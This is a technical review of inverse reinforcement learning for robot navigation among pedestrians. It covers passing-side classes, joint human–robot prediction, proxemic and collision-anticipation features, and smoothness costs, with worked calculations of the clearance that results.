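When two people meet, they can pass on either side, but every trajectory between these two options involves a collision and therefore has a very high cost. A sampler that starts on one side will hardly ever reach the other. Kretzschmar and colleagues solve this by dividing the possible trajectories into classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can bend gradually into the other without anyone colliding. The program samples each class separately, starting from the lowest-cost trajectory in that class.

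The choice between classes has its own weights:

P(ψ) ∝ exp(−θ_hom·f_hom(ψ))

Here ψ (psi) is a class and θ_hom is the list of class weights. The class features f_hom include which side people pass on, whether someone walks through the middle of a group, and the cost of the best trajectory in the class. If people in the recordings pass on the right four times out of five when both sides have the same trajectory cost, the two sides differ by ln 4 ≈ 1.4 in this separate cost. The robot always takes the more likely class, so here it would pass on the right every time, which would be wrong in a building where people keep left.

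Because of this division, the trajectory weights θ depend only on how people move after they have chosen a side. If someone walks 2 m further to pass a pillar on the other side, that affects the class weights but not the learned balance between clearance and smoothness. Learning that balance requires variation within each class.

The number of classes grows quickly: six meetings with two possible passing sides each give 64 combinations. Kretzschmar and colleagues keep only the few shortest routes around the fixed obstacles for each person, and consider passing on either side only when two people would come close to each other. If someone takes an omitted route, the robot assigns it zero probability until it replans.

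### When people react to the robot

Henry and colleagues, Kim and Pineau, and Pérez-Higueras all treat people as part of the surroundings, so in their models people move the same way whatever the robot does. Pérez-Higueras simplifies further by learning only from scenes in which people stand still, then applies the weights among moving people by replanning frequently. Each plan treats walkers as stationary, although someone crossing at 1.4 m/s will be 2.8 m away two seconds later. Kim and Pineau partly correct for this with a feature that marks cells people are about to enter.

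Even a good forecast of this kind fails when people would make way for the robot. If two people walk side by side towards the robot and fill the corridor, a planner that treats them as obstacles finds no path and stops the robot, even though they would probably have stepped aside.

To allow for this, Kretzschmar and colleagues predict the movements of the robot and the people around it together. They add up the features of everyone's movement, including the robot's, and apply one set of weights to the sum. The program then looks for the joint movement with the lowest weighted total. The robot drives its own part of that movement and expects the others to do theirs. This avoids an endless loop in which the robot's best path depends on the person's, which depends on the robot's.

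The method assumes that everyone cooperates to make the encounter comfortable for all. Suppose a robot and a person need 0.6 m more room between them, and the penalty for stepping aside is the square of the distance moved. If one of them does all the moving, the total penalty is 0.36, and if each moves 0.3 m, it is 0.18. The robot therefore moves 0.3 m and predicts that the person will do the same. If the person is looking at a phone and walks straight on, the clearance is 0.3 m too small.

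Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that the assumption that people cooperate would fail in an evacuation, where people put themselves first. For ordinary encounters, they rely on the robot replanning five times a second. In one trial, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the robot had planned to use, and the robot gave way. However, each new plan uses only people's current positions and velocities, so even after a pedestrian has failed to give way several times, the robot still predicts that they could start cooperating at any moment.

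Joint prediction also requires knowing everyone's destination. The same model can estimate each person's destination from their path so far, because a destination becomes less likely when that path would be a poor route to it under the learned weights. In the robot trials, Kretzschmar and colleagues supplied the destinations.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) learns separate weights for each person instead of assuming that everyone shares the same ones. One person may care more about avoiding others, and another about arriving soon. The program updates one person's weights while holding everyone else's fixed, predicts the trajectories again, then moves on to the next person, and repeats this until the weights settle. It predicts the trajectories with a solver from game theory, in which each person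 minimises their own cost while taking account of what the others do. If a hurried person has a low weight on avoiding others, the solver can predict that they will walk straight on and leave the robot to move aside.

The solver needs a model of how people move, and Chandra and colleagues assume constant velocity. The cost then has almost no curvature around a straight path, and the calculation breaks down because it divides by that curvature. They fix this by adding an amount to the variances that describe how randomly people act. They say this reduces the randomness and makes the predictions slightly less accurate, although adding a positive amount to a variance normally increases it. They chose the amount by rule of thumb and leave its effect on predicted behaviour as an open problem.

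Maximum-entropy learning with shared weights had a mean error in predicted position of 0.50 m, averaged over six collections of pedestrian recordings. Separate weights reduced it to 0.23 m. On Speedway, the group's own recordings of a busy campus crossing, the error fell from 0.40 m to 0.26 m. The Speedway result is weak evidence about how people react to each other. The researchers made its 500 scenes by combining only 20 recorded walks, three at a time, so many scenes probably bring together people who never met.

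Separate weights for each person are also harder to use on a robot. The robot has no recorded paths for a stranger, so it must start with someone else's weights or an average. A single encounter provides very little evidence for learning the stranger's own weights.

### Returning a range of answers

All these methods return one set of weights, even when the recordings fit many sets equally well. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such single answers are a problem because of this ambiguity and because real recordings are limited. Full Bayesian methods instead return a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the recordings:

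P(reward | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | reward) · P(reward)

In the corridor, such a distribution would include both (0.90, 1) and (1.40, 4). The robot could then calculate that both pairs lead to the same decision about a 0.5 m detour but different decisions about a 2 m one. It could ask for a demonstration with the 2 m detour, or choose the path whose worst plausible outcome is least bad.

The first method of this kind, from 2007, drew samples from the posterior. It had to solve a complete planning problem for each reward function it tried, which limited it to small problems. Bajgar and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They learn a distribution over Q*, here the total future reward after each move, and derive the reward from it:

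R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ·E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

The reward for a move is Q*, the total reward expected from that move onwards, minus the discounted total expected from s′, the situation after the move. γ now stands for the discount factor, which is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less. Calculating a reward from Q* takes one subtraction, whereas calculating Q* from a reward requires planning. A neural network outputs the average and spread of Q* for each situation, and approximate formulas convert these into a distribution over rewards.

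Like Kim and Pineau, Bajgar and colleagues assume that demonstrators choose better moves more often, with a fixed level of consistency. They also use the posterior to start the next demonstration where it would reduce the uncertainty most. They tested the method on grids, a simulated lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games, but not on robots among pedestrians. Their model doesn't include people who react to the robot.

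A posterior also depends on the prior the engineer chose. More passes through the same corridor can't separate weights that explain those paths equally well, so the prior still determines their relative probability. The posterior covers only preferences that the features can express. If a feature is missing, the posterior can become increasingly concentrated, as recordings are added, on weights that don't match anyone's preferences.

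## Features for distance to obstacles and to people

The formula that turns a distance in metres into a feature value limits which preferences the learned weights can represent. Two robots that use different formulas can learn from the same recordings and still keep different distances from the same wall.

### Three formulas for closeness to a wall

For walls and other fixed obstacles, Kretzschmar and colleagues take the inverse square of the distance to the nearest one and add it up over the trajectory:

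f_obstacle(ξ) = ∫ 1/d(t)² dt

Here d(t) is the distance at time t between the obstacle and the centre of the walker or robot. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, use a bell-shaped Gaussian curve instead:

f_obstacle(ξ) = Σ exp(−d_t²/D²)

The sum runs over time steps. The engineer chooses the length D, which sets how far the obstacle's influence extends. Che and colleagues learn the weights to predict how people walk around a robot, but set the robot's own reward by hand.

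A third option is to sort closeness into high, medium and low bins, with one feature for each. The feature for the current bin is 1 and the other two are 0. Kim and Pineau code their crowd features this way. The table applies all three formulas to a wall, with illustrative values for D and bin limits at 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

| Distance to the wall | Inverse square (per m²) | Gaussian, D = 0.6 m | Gaussian, D = 1.2 m | Bin |
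|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 11.1 | 0.78 | 0.94 | High |
| 0.6 m | 2.8 | 0.37 | 0.78 | Medium |
| 1.2 m | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.37 | Medium |
| 2.4 m | 0.17 | 0.0000001 | 0.018 | Low |

If the feature is the inverse square of distance, halving the distance quadruples the penalty, whatever the weight. This formula can't represent the preference of someone who dislikes the robot being within half a metre of a wall but is indifferent beyond that. A weight large enough to keep the robot half a metre from walls also pushes it away from walls a metre off, so it drives down the exact middle of an empty corridor.

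The inverse square grows without limit as d approaches zero, but it doesn't guarantee against collisions because d is measured from the robot's centre. A robot 0.6 m wide touches the wall at d = 0.3 m, where the feature is only 11.1. Scraping the wall for 0.1 seconds then adds 1.1 to the feature's total, about as much as driving at d = 1.2 m for 1.6 seconds. Subtracting the robot's radius from d would make the feature infinite at contact.

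The Gaussian levels off at short and long distances. It is steepest at D/√2, or 0.42 m when D is 0.6 m, and it never exceeds 1, so the weight is the largest penalty the feature can add in one time step. With D = 0.6 m, the feature hardly distinguishes 1.2 m from 2.4 m. A weight of 55 would make the penalties at those distances differ by one unit, but the penalty at 0.3 m would then be 43. The program can't learn D, because D is inside the exponential and a weight only multiplies the feature. The engineer can supply several Gaussians with different values of D and let the program learn a weight for each, but the program then has more weights to estimate from the recordings.

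Bins can give each range of distances any penalty, even a higher one for medium distances than for short ones. Within a bin, however, the penalty is the same at every distance. A planner that favors short paths will therefore route the robot just over 0.5 m from the wall, at the near edge of the medium bin, whenever that shortens the path. Bins also have no slope for Kretzschmar's sampler to follow.

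The choice of feature matters most at distances that the recordings don't contain. Suppose the demonstrators were always 0.6 m or 1.2 m from the wall, and their choices imply that the penalty per second is one unit higher at the shorter distance. To match this, the weight must be 0.48 for the inverse square and 2.9 for the Gaussian with D = 0.6 m. Moving in from 0.6 m to 0.3 m then adds another 4.0 units per second under the inverse square and only 1.2 under the Gaussian. The bins can't represent the difference in penalty between 0.6 m and 1.2 m, and no recording determines their weight for high closeness.

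Both continuous formulas count only the nearest obstacle, so they give the same value for driving half a metre from a single wall as for driving through a gap with a wall half a metre away on either side. To learn that people dislike tight passages, the program would need another feature, such as the width of the free space.

### Personal space

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the usual reference for proxemics, the anthropologist Edward T. Hall divided the space around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones. The range of 1.2 to 3.6 m mentioned earlier is the social zone. The intimate and personal zones are closer to the person, and the public zone is farther away. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* lists keeping appropriate distances and not driving between people who are talking among the norms a robot should follow.

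Hall's zones describe people who are interacting, and they fit poorly in a corridor. In the 2.4 m corridor from the first example, a robot and a person who each keep 0.3 m from their own wall have 0.7 m between them, so every pass takes place well inside the 1.2 m boundary. A feature that is 1 inside that boundary and 0 outside it would switch on in every recording and couldn't distinguish a driver who leaves 0.7 m from one who leaves 0.3 m. The zones also don't account for movement. A person a metre ahead is in the same zone whether they are walking towards the robot or away from it.

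Most learned cost functions use a continuous measure. Kretzschmar and colleagues apply the inverse square to the distance between each pair of people, or of person and robot, and sum the results. Ten people 3 m away count as much as one person 0.95 m away. Che and colleagues apply the Gaussian to the distance between person and robot. They also noticed that people avoid cutting in front of a robot, especially when they think it has priority, so they add a second Gaussian centred on a point ahead of the robot and aligned with its heading. Without this feature, the cost function would give the same value to crossing a metre in front of the robot as to crossing a metre behind it.

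### Density and flow in a crowd

In a crowd, an engineer can describe each grid cell with summary figures instead of tracking every person. Henry and colleagues divide density into four bins, so the learned cost can approximate any curve with four steps. For flow, they average the velocities of people in nearby cells and compare this average with the robot's direction of movement. Four 45° direction bins and three speed bins give twelve features, ranging from a slow flow in the robot's direction to a fast flow straight at it. The program learned low costs for moving with the flow and much higher costs for the other directions.

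Averaging velocities loses some information. Two people walking in opposite directions at 1.4 m/s have an average velocity of zero, just like two people standing still. The direction bins run from 0° to 180° and don't distinguish left from right, so no weight can represent a preference for keeping right. Henry and colleagues list a preference for one side among the trade-offs they want to learn, but with these features a robot can learn it only indirectly, by following people who have it.

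Kim and Pineau use four quantities per cell: the density of points, their speed, the direction of movement, and the distance from the cell to the goal. Each quantity has a high, a medium and a low bin, which makes twelve features. They chose coarse bins to limit the effect of noisy measurements. Density is the number of points that a depth camera records in the cell. A pillar also produces points, so it resembles a dense crowd that never moves. Someone 4 m away covers a sixteenth of the pixels that the same person covers at 1 m, so a fixed threshold for high density is harder to reach in distant cells.

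Direction is coded as risk. A cell is high-risk if points are moving into it from a neighbouring cell, and medium-risk if they are coming from two cells away. It is low-risk if the points in it are moving out. When some points are leaving and others are arriving from next door, the cell counts as high-risk. Typical learned weights, where a positive number is a cost, were:

| Bin | Density | Speed | Direction (risk) | Distance to goal |
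|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Medium | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Low | −1.2 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.4 |

The wheelchair may have to choose between a crowded cell that people are leaving and an empty cell that someone is about to enter, both far from the goal. Their costs are:

crowded but emptying: 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0

empty but about to fill: −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8

The crowded cell is 1.8 units cheaper. Low density instead of high saves 2.2 units, but people leaving instead of arriving saves 4.0, so direction outweighs density. The driver's choices imply that where people are going matters more than where they are now. (The negative costs cause no trouble. The wheelchair only moves straight or diagonally forward, so every route to the same cell has the same number of moves, and adding a constant to every cell leaves their ranking unchanged.)

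A cell with nobody in or near it meets none of the three definitions of risk. If all three direction features are then zero, the values in the table give the cell a cost of −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9, slightly higher than that of the crowded cell that people are leaving. The wheelchair would therefore drive into the space behind departing people rather than across an open floor. This could result from how the features were coded rather than how the driver behaved, because a fourth bin for "no movement nearby" would have had its own weight.

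The twelve weights are also added independently, so the difference between people approaching and people moving away is 4.0 units whether the cell is packed or nearly empty. An approaching crowd is presumably worse than one approaching person. Henry's flow features avoid this restriction for direction and speed, because each combination has its own weight. Doing the same for all four of Kim and Pineau's quantities would take 81 weights, and many of the combinations would be rare in 17 recordings of one to three minutes. Kim and Pineau describe the choice of base features as an open problem.

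### Groups and passing sides

Kretzschmar and colleagues use an angle to describe which side two people choose when they pass each other. As they pass, the line from one to the other turns through about half a circle. The angle of this turn is positive if they pass on the right and negative if they pass on the left. The program adds up the angles for all pairs and applies one weight to the total.

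This works for people who meet head-on, but overtaking can cancel it out. When two people meet and both keep right, each has the other on the left, so the line between them turns anticlockwise. People who keep right may overtake slower walkers on the left. The slower walker is then on the right and the line turns clockwise, so the angle has the opposite sign. If the recordings contain equal numbers of head-on meetings and these overtakings, the average angle is zero and the program learns no preference. If they contain mostly head-on meetings, the robot learns to keep right and will also tend to overtake on the right. Separate features for meeting and overtaking would solve this.

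The same angles show whether someone has walked between members of a group, because one member's angle is then positive and another's is negative. The feature counts the groups each person splits this way, provided the robot can recognise who belongs together. It ignores the size of the gap, so driving between two people talking a metre apart counts the same as driving between two members of a tour group on opposite sides of a lobby.

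### A closer, faster pass at the same price

The program adds up inverse-square closeness over time, so the robot can lower this cost by hurrying. Suppose the robot drives past a standing person in a straight line at a constant speed v, and their centres are a distance d apart at the closest point. If the robot reaches that point at t = 0, it has vt metres to go or has gone vt metres past it at any other time. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the two is d² + v²t². The total closeness is

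∫ dt / (d² + v²t²) = [arctan(vt/d) / (vd)] = π/(vd)

for t from minus infinity to infinity. If the person is also walking in a straight line, v is the relative speed of the two. The infinite limits are an approximation, but half of the total accumulates while the robot is within d metres of the closest point along its path.

The total depends only on the product of v and d, so passing at half the distance and twice the speed gives the same total. It is π/1.2 ≈ 2.6 both at 1 m/s with the centres 1.2 m apart and at 2 m/s with the centres 0.6 m apart. For a robot 0.6 m wide and a person 0.5 m wide, the first pass leaves a gap of 65 cm and the second leaves 5 cm, but no weight on this feature can make the robot choose the first over the second.

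A robot also incurs a larger penalty for waiting politely near someone than for driving past. Stopping for 5 seconds with its centre a metre from the person adds 5 units, while passing at that distance at 1 m/s adds 3.1.

The total becomes very large when the relative speed is close to zero. Two friends who walk side by side for 10 seconds with their centres 0.7 m apart add about 20 units, as much as 20 head-on passes between strangers who each walk at 1.3 m/s and keep their centres 1.2 m apart. Recordings with many friends therefore lower the learned weight on closeness, and a robot using this weight will give strangers less room than strangers give each other. A separate closeness feature for members of the same group would prevent this.

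The Gaussian doesn't produce the same tie. Its total over the pass is √π·D·exp(−d²/D²)/v, which for D = 0.6 m is ten times higher for the close, fast pass than for the wide, slow one. But doubling the speed at a given distance still halves the total. The same holds for every feature that depends only on position, because a faster robot spends less time in each place.

### Which added features repair this

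A feature for speed alone doesn't solve the problem. Kretzschmar and colleagues include one, the squared speed added up over time, which comes to 10v for a 10 m path at constant speed. It makes the fast pass more expensive than the slow one, but it penalises speed just as much in an empty corridor. It can even combine badly with closeness. If travel time, squared speed and closeness all have a weight of 1, the cost of driving 10 m past a standing person is

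10/v + 10v + π/(vd)

Without the person, the last term disappears and the optimal speed is 1 m/s. A person whose centre is 0.8 m from the robot's path raises the optimal constant speed to about 1.2 m/s, so the robot speeds up.

A better fix is a feature that depends on both speed and distance. Che and colleagues designed one for another purpose, to estimate whether a person believes the robot will give way. It divides the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other by the square of the distance between them. They treat distances below 1 m as 1 m to keep the numbers stable, and sum the values over only the past few seconds.

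Over a complete pass, this feature would cancel out, because the closing speed becomes negative once the robot has passed. Counting only the approach, and leaving out the 1 m floor, gives exactly 1/d. Halving the distance then doubles the cost at any speed, which breaks the tie. But this feature doesn't penalise fast passes, because a faster approach has a higher closing speed for a proportionally shorter time.

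To penalise fast passes near people, the engineer can divide the squared relative speed by the squared distance. For a straight pass at constant relative speed v and closest distance d, the total over time is πv/d.

| Feature | Total over a pass | 1.2 m at 1 m/s | 0.6 m at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square closeness | π/(vd) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Squared speed on a 10 m path | 10v | 10 | 20 |
| Closing speed over squared distance, approach only | 1/d | 0.83 | 1.7 |
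| Squared relative speed over squared distance | πv/d | 2.6 | 10.5 |

If the first and last features have weights θ₁ and θ₂, their combined cost is (π/d)(θ₁/v + θ₂v), which is lowest at v = √(θ₁/θ₂). Together, these features let the program learn a preferred speed for passing people, and the cost of deviating from that speed grows as the distance shrinks. Demonstrators must vary their speed for this to work, which wasn't possible with Kim and Pineau's constant-speed wheelchair.

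### Anticipating a collision

Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, criticise both the inverse square and the Gaussian because they depend only on position. Earlier experiments had found that walkers look ahead and control the minimum predicted distance, which is how close two people would come if both kept their present course. Gonon and Billard therefore add a feature for anticipated collisions:

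f_collision = g/τ²

The time to collision, τ, is how long it would take the robot and the person to touch if neither changed course. The factor g is close to 1 when they are clearly on a collision course and falls towards 0 when they will miss each other. g changes gradually because the learning method needs a gradient. The 1/τ² part comes from an earlier study of how pedestrians in crowds interact.

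At a time to collision of 2 seconds the feature is about 0.25, and at 1 second it is about 1. If someone approaches from far away and then turns aside with τ seconds left, the values add up to roughly 1/τ. The total is therefore about 0.5 for turning with 2 seconds left and 1 for turning with 1 second left. A robot that drives twice as fast must turn aside at twice the distance to keep the same total.

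The feature doesn't distinguish between the two passes in the table. Both robots are on course to miss the person, one by 65 cm and the other by 5 cm, so the cost is close to zero for both. Anticipated collision mainly determines when the robot starts to avoid someone, and a distance feature is still needed to determine how much room it leaves. Gonon and Billard keep one, a Gaussian equivalent to D = 0.71 m.

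They trained two versions of the cost function, with different measures of acceleration, on 22 scenes from a shopping mall, each 4.8 seconds long. To make the weights comparable, they scaled every feature by its 80th percentile in the data. In one version, anticipated collision had a weight of 0.0137, about 20 times the weight of closeness (0.0007). In the other, it had a weight of 0.66, about 7 times the weight of closeness (0.10).

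This fits the claim that walkers respond more to predicted collisions than to distance itself, but 22 scenes is a small sample. The two features also overlap, since people on a collision course soon get close, so the program may assign one feature weight that belongs to the other. Any friends walking together in the mall would have lowered the weight on closeness further.

The formula penalizes slow collisions too weakly. To avoid dividing by zero, Gonon and Billard add a small amount to the squared distance left before contact. For two people walking straight at each other, the feature at the moment of contact is about 27 at 1 m/s, but only 0.16 at 0.1 m/s. It thus penalizes gently bumping into someone less than being 2 seconds away from a collision. Gonon and Billard list a stronger penalty for slow contact among the improvements their robot needs.

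### A proxemic reward set by hand

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, use no demonstrations. Their robot learns by trial and error in a simulator, so they have to write the reward first. They surround each person with a cost field that is the sum of four Gaussians, one for each of Hall's zones:

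φ(d) = Σ A_k exp(−(d − μ_k)² / 2σ_k²)

| Zone | Centre μ | Spread σ | Height A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

The researchers set all twelve numbers themselves. The field is 0.49 at 0.3 m, 0.38 at 0.6 m, 0.17 at 1.2 m and 0.05 at 2.4 m. Moving in from 0.6 m to 0.3 m raises the cost by 27%, whereas the inverse square quadruples it. Where several people's fields overlap, the costs add up, which discourages the robot from driving between people who stand close together, even without a feature for groups.

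The field ignores people's speed and direction because, Soualhi and colleagues argue, ordinary detectors supply positions more reliably than velocities. Gonon and Billard's learned weights suggest that motion does matter, since they penalize anticipated collisions far more heavily than closeness. Soualhi and colleagues also tried fields aligned with each person's walking direction, but the circular fields kept the robot farther from people. They attribute this to the training, in which a field that rotates whenever someone turns gives the robot an erratic signal.

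The program averages the field over everything within 5 m of the robot, rather than using only the value at the robot's own position. The weights in this average fall off slowly, over about 3.3 m, which blurs the zones. For example, moving from 0.3 m to 0.6 m away from a single person lowers the average by only about 1%. The reward is the decrease in this average from one time step to the next, multiplied by 15. Over a whole trip these rewards almost cancel, because the robot loses reward when it approaches someone and regains it when it leaves. They don't cancel completely because discounting reduces later rewards by 1% per step, so the early loss counts slightly more than the later gain.

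The reward nevertheless changed the robot's behaviour in simulation, probably because it gives immediate feedback on each move. In a corridor with 15 simulated pedestrians, a robot using one type of neural network had an average closest distance to people of 0.16 m on successful trips when trained without a social reward, and 0.67 m when trained with the proxemic reward. The proxemic reward also made its paths about 6% longer. With the same network, a reward based on relative speed gave a distance of 0.35 m. The comparison somewhat favours the proxemic reward because several of the measures record the closeness it penalises. The pedestrians also follow a collision-avoidance formula, so the results don't show whether real people would prefer these distances.

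Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to replace hand-set values like the factor of 15. Raising it made the robot keep more distance but reach its goal less often, and the researchers had only their own judgement to decide where to stop. An engineer with recordings could instead use the four Gaussians as features and learn their heights. The centres and spreads would still be set by hand, and the recordings would have to cover all four zones. Recordings from a 2.4 m corridor, where the gaps at passing are below about 0.7 m, would provide little evidence about how much people mind a robot 2.6 m away.

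## Features for smooth motion, and how they combine with distance to set a clearance

A distance feature can't set a clearance by itself, because it always favours more distance. A robot that minimised only its closeness to people would keep moving away until it ran out of space. The penalty for moving aside prevents this, and much of that penalty comes from smoothness features. The clearance therefore depends on both kinds of feature, and on how early the robot detects the person.

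### Ways to measure smoothness

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in speed or in direction. Kretzschmar and colleagues add up its square over the trajectory:

f_acceleration(ξ) = ∫ |a(t)|² dt

A squared-jerk feature does the same with jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. When jerk is low, the forces on a passenger build up gradually. Curvature is κ = 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the path at a given point, so it depends only on the path's shape. The turning rate, ω = v/R, is how fast the heading changes, in radians per second (a full circle is about 6.3 radians). The table shows what each feature adds per second, or per metre for curvature, during three movements.

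| Feature | Circle of radius 1 m at 1 m/s | Same circle at 2 m/s | Steady braking at 2 m/s² in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared acceleration | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Squared jerk | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| Squared curvature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared turning rate | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A robot with only a jerk feature can brake hard, as long as the braking builds up and fades gradually. With only a curvature or turning-rate feature, it can also brake suddenly.

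Squaring the acceleration penalizes gradual changes in velocity less than abrupt ones. If velocity changes by 1 m/s at a steady rate, squared acceleration adds up to 1 unit when the change takes one second and half a unit when it takes two. The absolute value of acceleration adds up to 1 unit in both cases. Gonon and Billard trained one cost function with each feature. Simulated walkers changed velocity gradually under the squared version and reached their preferred velocity sooner under the absolute version. On recordings from a university campus that were not used to train either version, the squared version predicted positions better in the near term, while the absolute version was better further ahead.

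### What people minimise when they walk

In *The formation of trajectories during goal-oriented locomotion in humans. II*, Pham, Hicheur and colleagues (2007) recorded 709 walks by six people to a doorway about 1 m wide, set in 40 combinations of position and orientation. For each combination, they compared the average walk with the trajectories that minimise squared speed, acceleration, jerk and snap (the rate of change of jerk).

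For the 20 doorways that required the most turning, the largest error along the path averaged 10.3 cm for jerk, 10.7 cm for snap and 14.7 cm for acceleration. Individual walks varied around their own average by 15.1 cm at the most variable point. On straight and gently curved paths, the three features did about equally well. A robot that edges aside in a corridor mostly drives such paths, so recordings from the corridor would provide little evidence about which feature is right.

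Pham and colleagues took each walk's duration, and its speeds and accelerations at both ends, from the recordings. When they let the program choose the end values, it returned values close to zero, which no walker had shown. Brown, Seethapathi and Srinivasan (2020) argue in *A unified energy optimality criterion predicts human navigation paths and speeds* that moving more slowly always reduces jerk, so the smoothest walk across a room would take infinitely long. A smoothness feature can predict a walker's speed only if someone fixes the duration first or adds a penalty for time.

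Brown and colleagues measured energy use instead. Seventeen people walked in circles of different sizes at set speeds while the researchers analysed their breath. The power they used, in watts per kilogram of body mass, closely followed

power = 2.20 + 1.21v² + 0.97ω²

Dividing by v gives the energy per metre, which is lowest at 1.35 m/s in a straight line and at about 1.0 m/s on a circle of radius 1 m. When people then walked in circles at whatever speed felt natural, nearly all chose speeds whose energy cost was within 2% of the minimum. With an added cost for changing speed, the formula also predicted how much people slow down at a bend in a corridor, without being fitted to walking behaviour.

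This is better evidence for a squared turning-rate feature than Pham's results are for jerk, because it accounts for speeds as well as paths. However, it covers only healthy adults who were in no hurry and had nobody to avoid. Brown and colleagues also accept that jerk or acceleration may matter when people start and stop. Saving energy doesn't produce clearance, so the researchers had to impose a minimum distance from the door frames to predict paths through doorways.

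The objection about speed mostly doesn't apply to Kretzschmar's features. They include travel time and squared speed, which match the first two terms of the energy formula and give the robot a preferred speed. They don't include turning rate, but they do include squared acceleration, which equals v²ω² on a curve and so also makes the robot slow down for bends.

Cost functions based on curvature can leave out speed. Chitour, Jean and Mason (2010), in *Optimal control models of the goal-oriented human locomotion*, define the cost as the path's length plus penalties for curvature and its rate of change. They justify leaving out speed by noting that walkers cross a room at an almost constant pace. They also assume that people walk in the direction they face, which suits a wheeled robot. But this cost can't represent slowing down for a bend, and they left the comparison with recorded walks to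 a later study.

Two research groups can use the same features and still learn very different weights. Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, recorded 400 walks by ten people. They used the same features along the path as Mombaur's group had in 2010: time, the squares of forward, sideways and turning acceleration, and how far the walker faces away from the goal. Relative to the weight on time, the weight on sideways acceleration was 0.7 in the earlier study and 2.6 in the later one. The weight on turning acceleration was 1.7 in the earlier study and practically zero in the later one.

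The walks and the fitting programs differed, and Maroger and colleagues added a cost for missing the goal. The features also overlap, since someone who keeps facing the goal rarely needs to turn sharply, so the program may have moved weight from one feature to the other. The ten people also differed from one another, although six were statistically indistinguishable. An engineer therefore can't take a single human weight on smooth motion from the literature.

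### Why a robot starts to swerve early

Suppose a robot driving down a corridor has to move d metres sideways in T seconds, with no sideways speed at the start or the end. The movement with the least squared acceleration pushes hardest at the start. The push weakens steadily, reverses halfway and brakes hardest at the end:

a(t) = (6d/T²)(1 − 2t/T)

Squaring this and adding it up over the T seconds gives

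∫ a(t)² dt = 12d²/T³

This movement has the lowest penalty of any sideways movement with the same d and T. The penalty for moving 1 m aside is 1.5 units if the robot takes 2 seconds and 0.19 if it takes 4, so doubling the time divides the penalty by eight.

Squared jerk depends on time even more strongly. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* (2026), a paper on arm movements, gives the formula for the movement with the least jerk. Integrated over that movement, squared jerk works out to 720d²/T⁵, where d is the distance and T the duration. Moving 1 m gives 22.5 m²/s⁵ in 2 seconds and 0.70 m²/s⁵ in 4 seconds.

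Smoothness alone would make the robot start as early as possible, but moving over early means driving closer to the wall for longer. If this costs c units per second, the total is 12θ_a d²/T³ + cT, where θ_a is the weight on squared acceleration. It is lowest at

T = (36θ_a d²/c)^(1/4)

For a 1 m swerve with θ_a = 1 and c = 0.14, the robot starts to move over 4 seconds before it reaches the person, which is 8 m away at a closing speed of 2 m/s. If θ_a is sixteen times smaller, it starts 2 seconds before, at 4 m. The smoothness weight therefore changes when the robot starts to avoid a person, even though the smoothness feature doesn't refer to people.

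### The clearance that results

Now suppose a robot and a person approach each other exactly head-on at a closing speed v. The robot has T seconds of warning before they meet. It swerves out by d, passes the person and takes another T seconds to return to its line. The two swerves cost 24d²/T³ in squared acceleration. The pass itself adds π/(vd) in inverse-square closeness, as derived earlier. With a weight θ_c on closeness, the total cost is

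24θ_a d²/T³ + πθ_c/(vd)

The first term rises with d and the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives 48θ_a d/T³ = πθ_c/(vd²), and therefore

d³ = πθ_c T³ / (48θ_a v)

Both weights in the table are 1. The last column subtracts half the width of a 0.6 m wide robot and half the width of a 0.5 m wide person.

| Warning | Closing speed | Distance between centres | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
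| 4 s | 2 m/s | 1.28 m | 73 cm |
| 2.9 s | 2.8 m/s | 0.82 m | 27 cm |
| 2 s | 2 m/s | 0.64 m | 9 cm |
| 1 s | 2 m/s | 0.32 m | None: they collide |

The same weights produce a comfortable pass, a near miss and a collision. In the first two rows, the robot notices people 8 m away. At 2 m/s, each second of warning adds 32 cm to the distance between centres. A higher closing speed reduces clearance in two ways, because the robot has less warning and because a quicker pass adds less to the total closeness.

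The term π/(vd) in the formula treats the pass as a straight line at distance d, although the robot is at that distance only for an instant. Adding up the closeness along the curved path lowers the clearances by only about 1%. The formula also assumes, more importantly, that the person keeps walking straight, both keep a constant forward speed, the robot can slide sideways without turning, and there are no walls. In the 2.4 m corridor from the first example, a robot 1.28 m from the person would have only 27 cm between its side and the far wall, so a feature for obstacles would bring it back towards the person.

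The clearance also depends on how the planner divides the swerving and counts pairs. Kretzschmar's planner models each party as doing half of the swerving, which halves the acceleration term, and its distance feature counts every pair twice, once from each side. Together, these differences make d³ four times larger, so with 4 seconds of warning and the same equal weights, the clearance is 2.03 m instead of 1.28 m. Copying weights from this planner into one that moves only the robot and counts each pair once would reduce the clearance by over a third.

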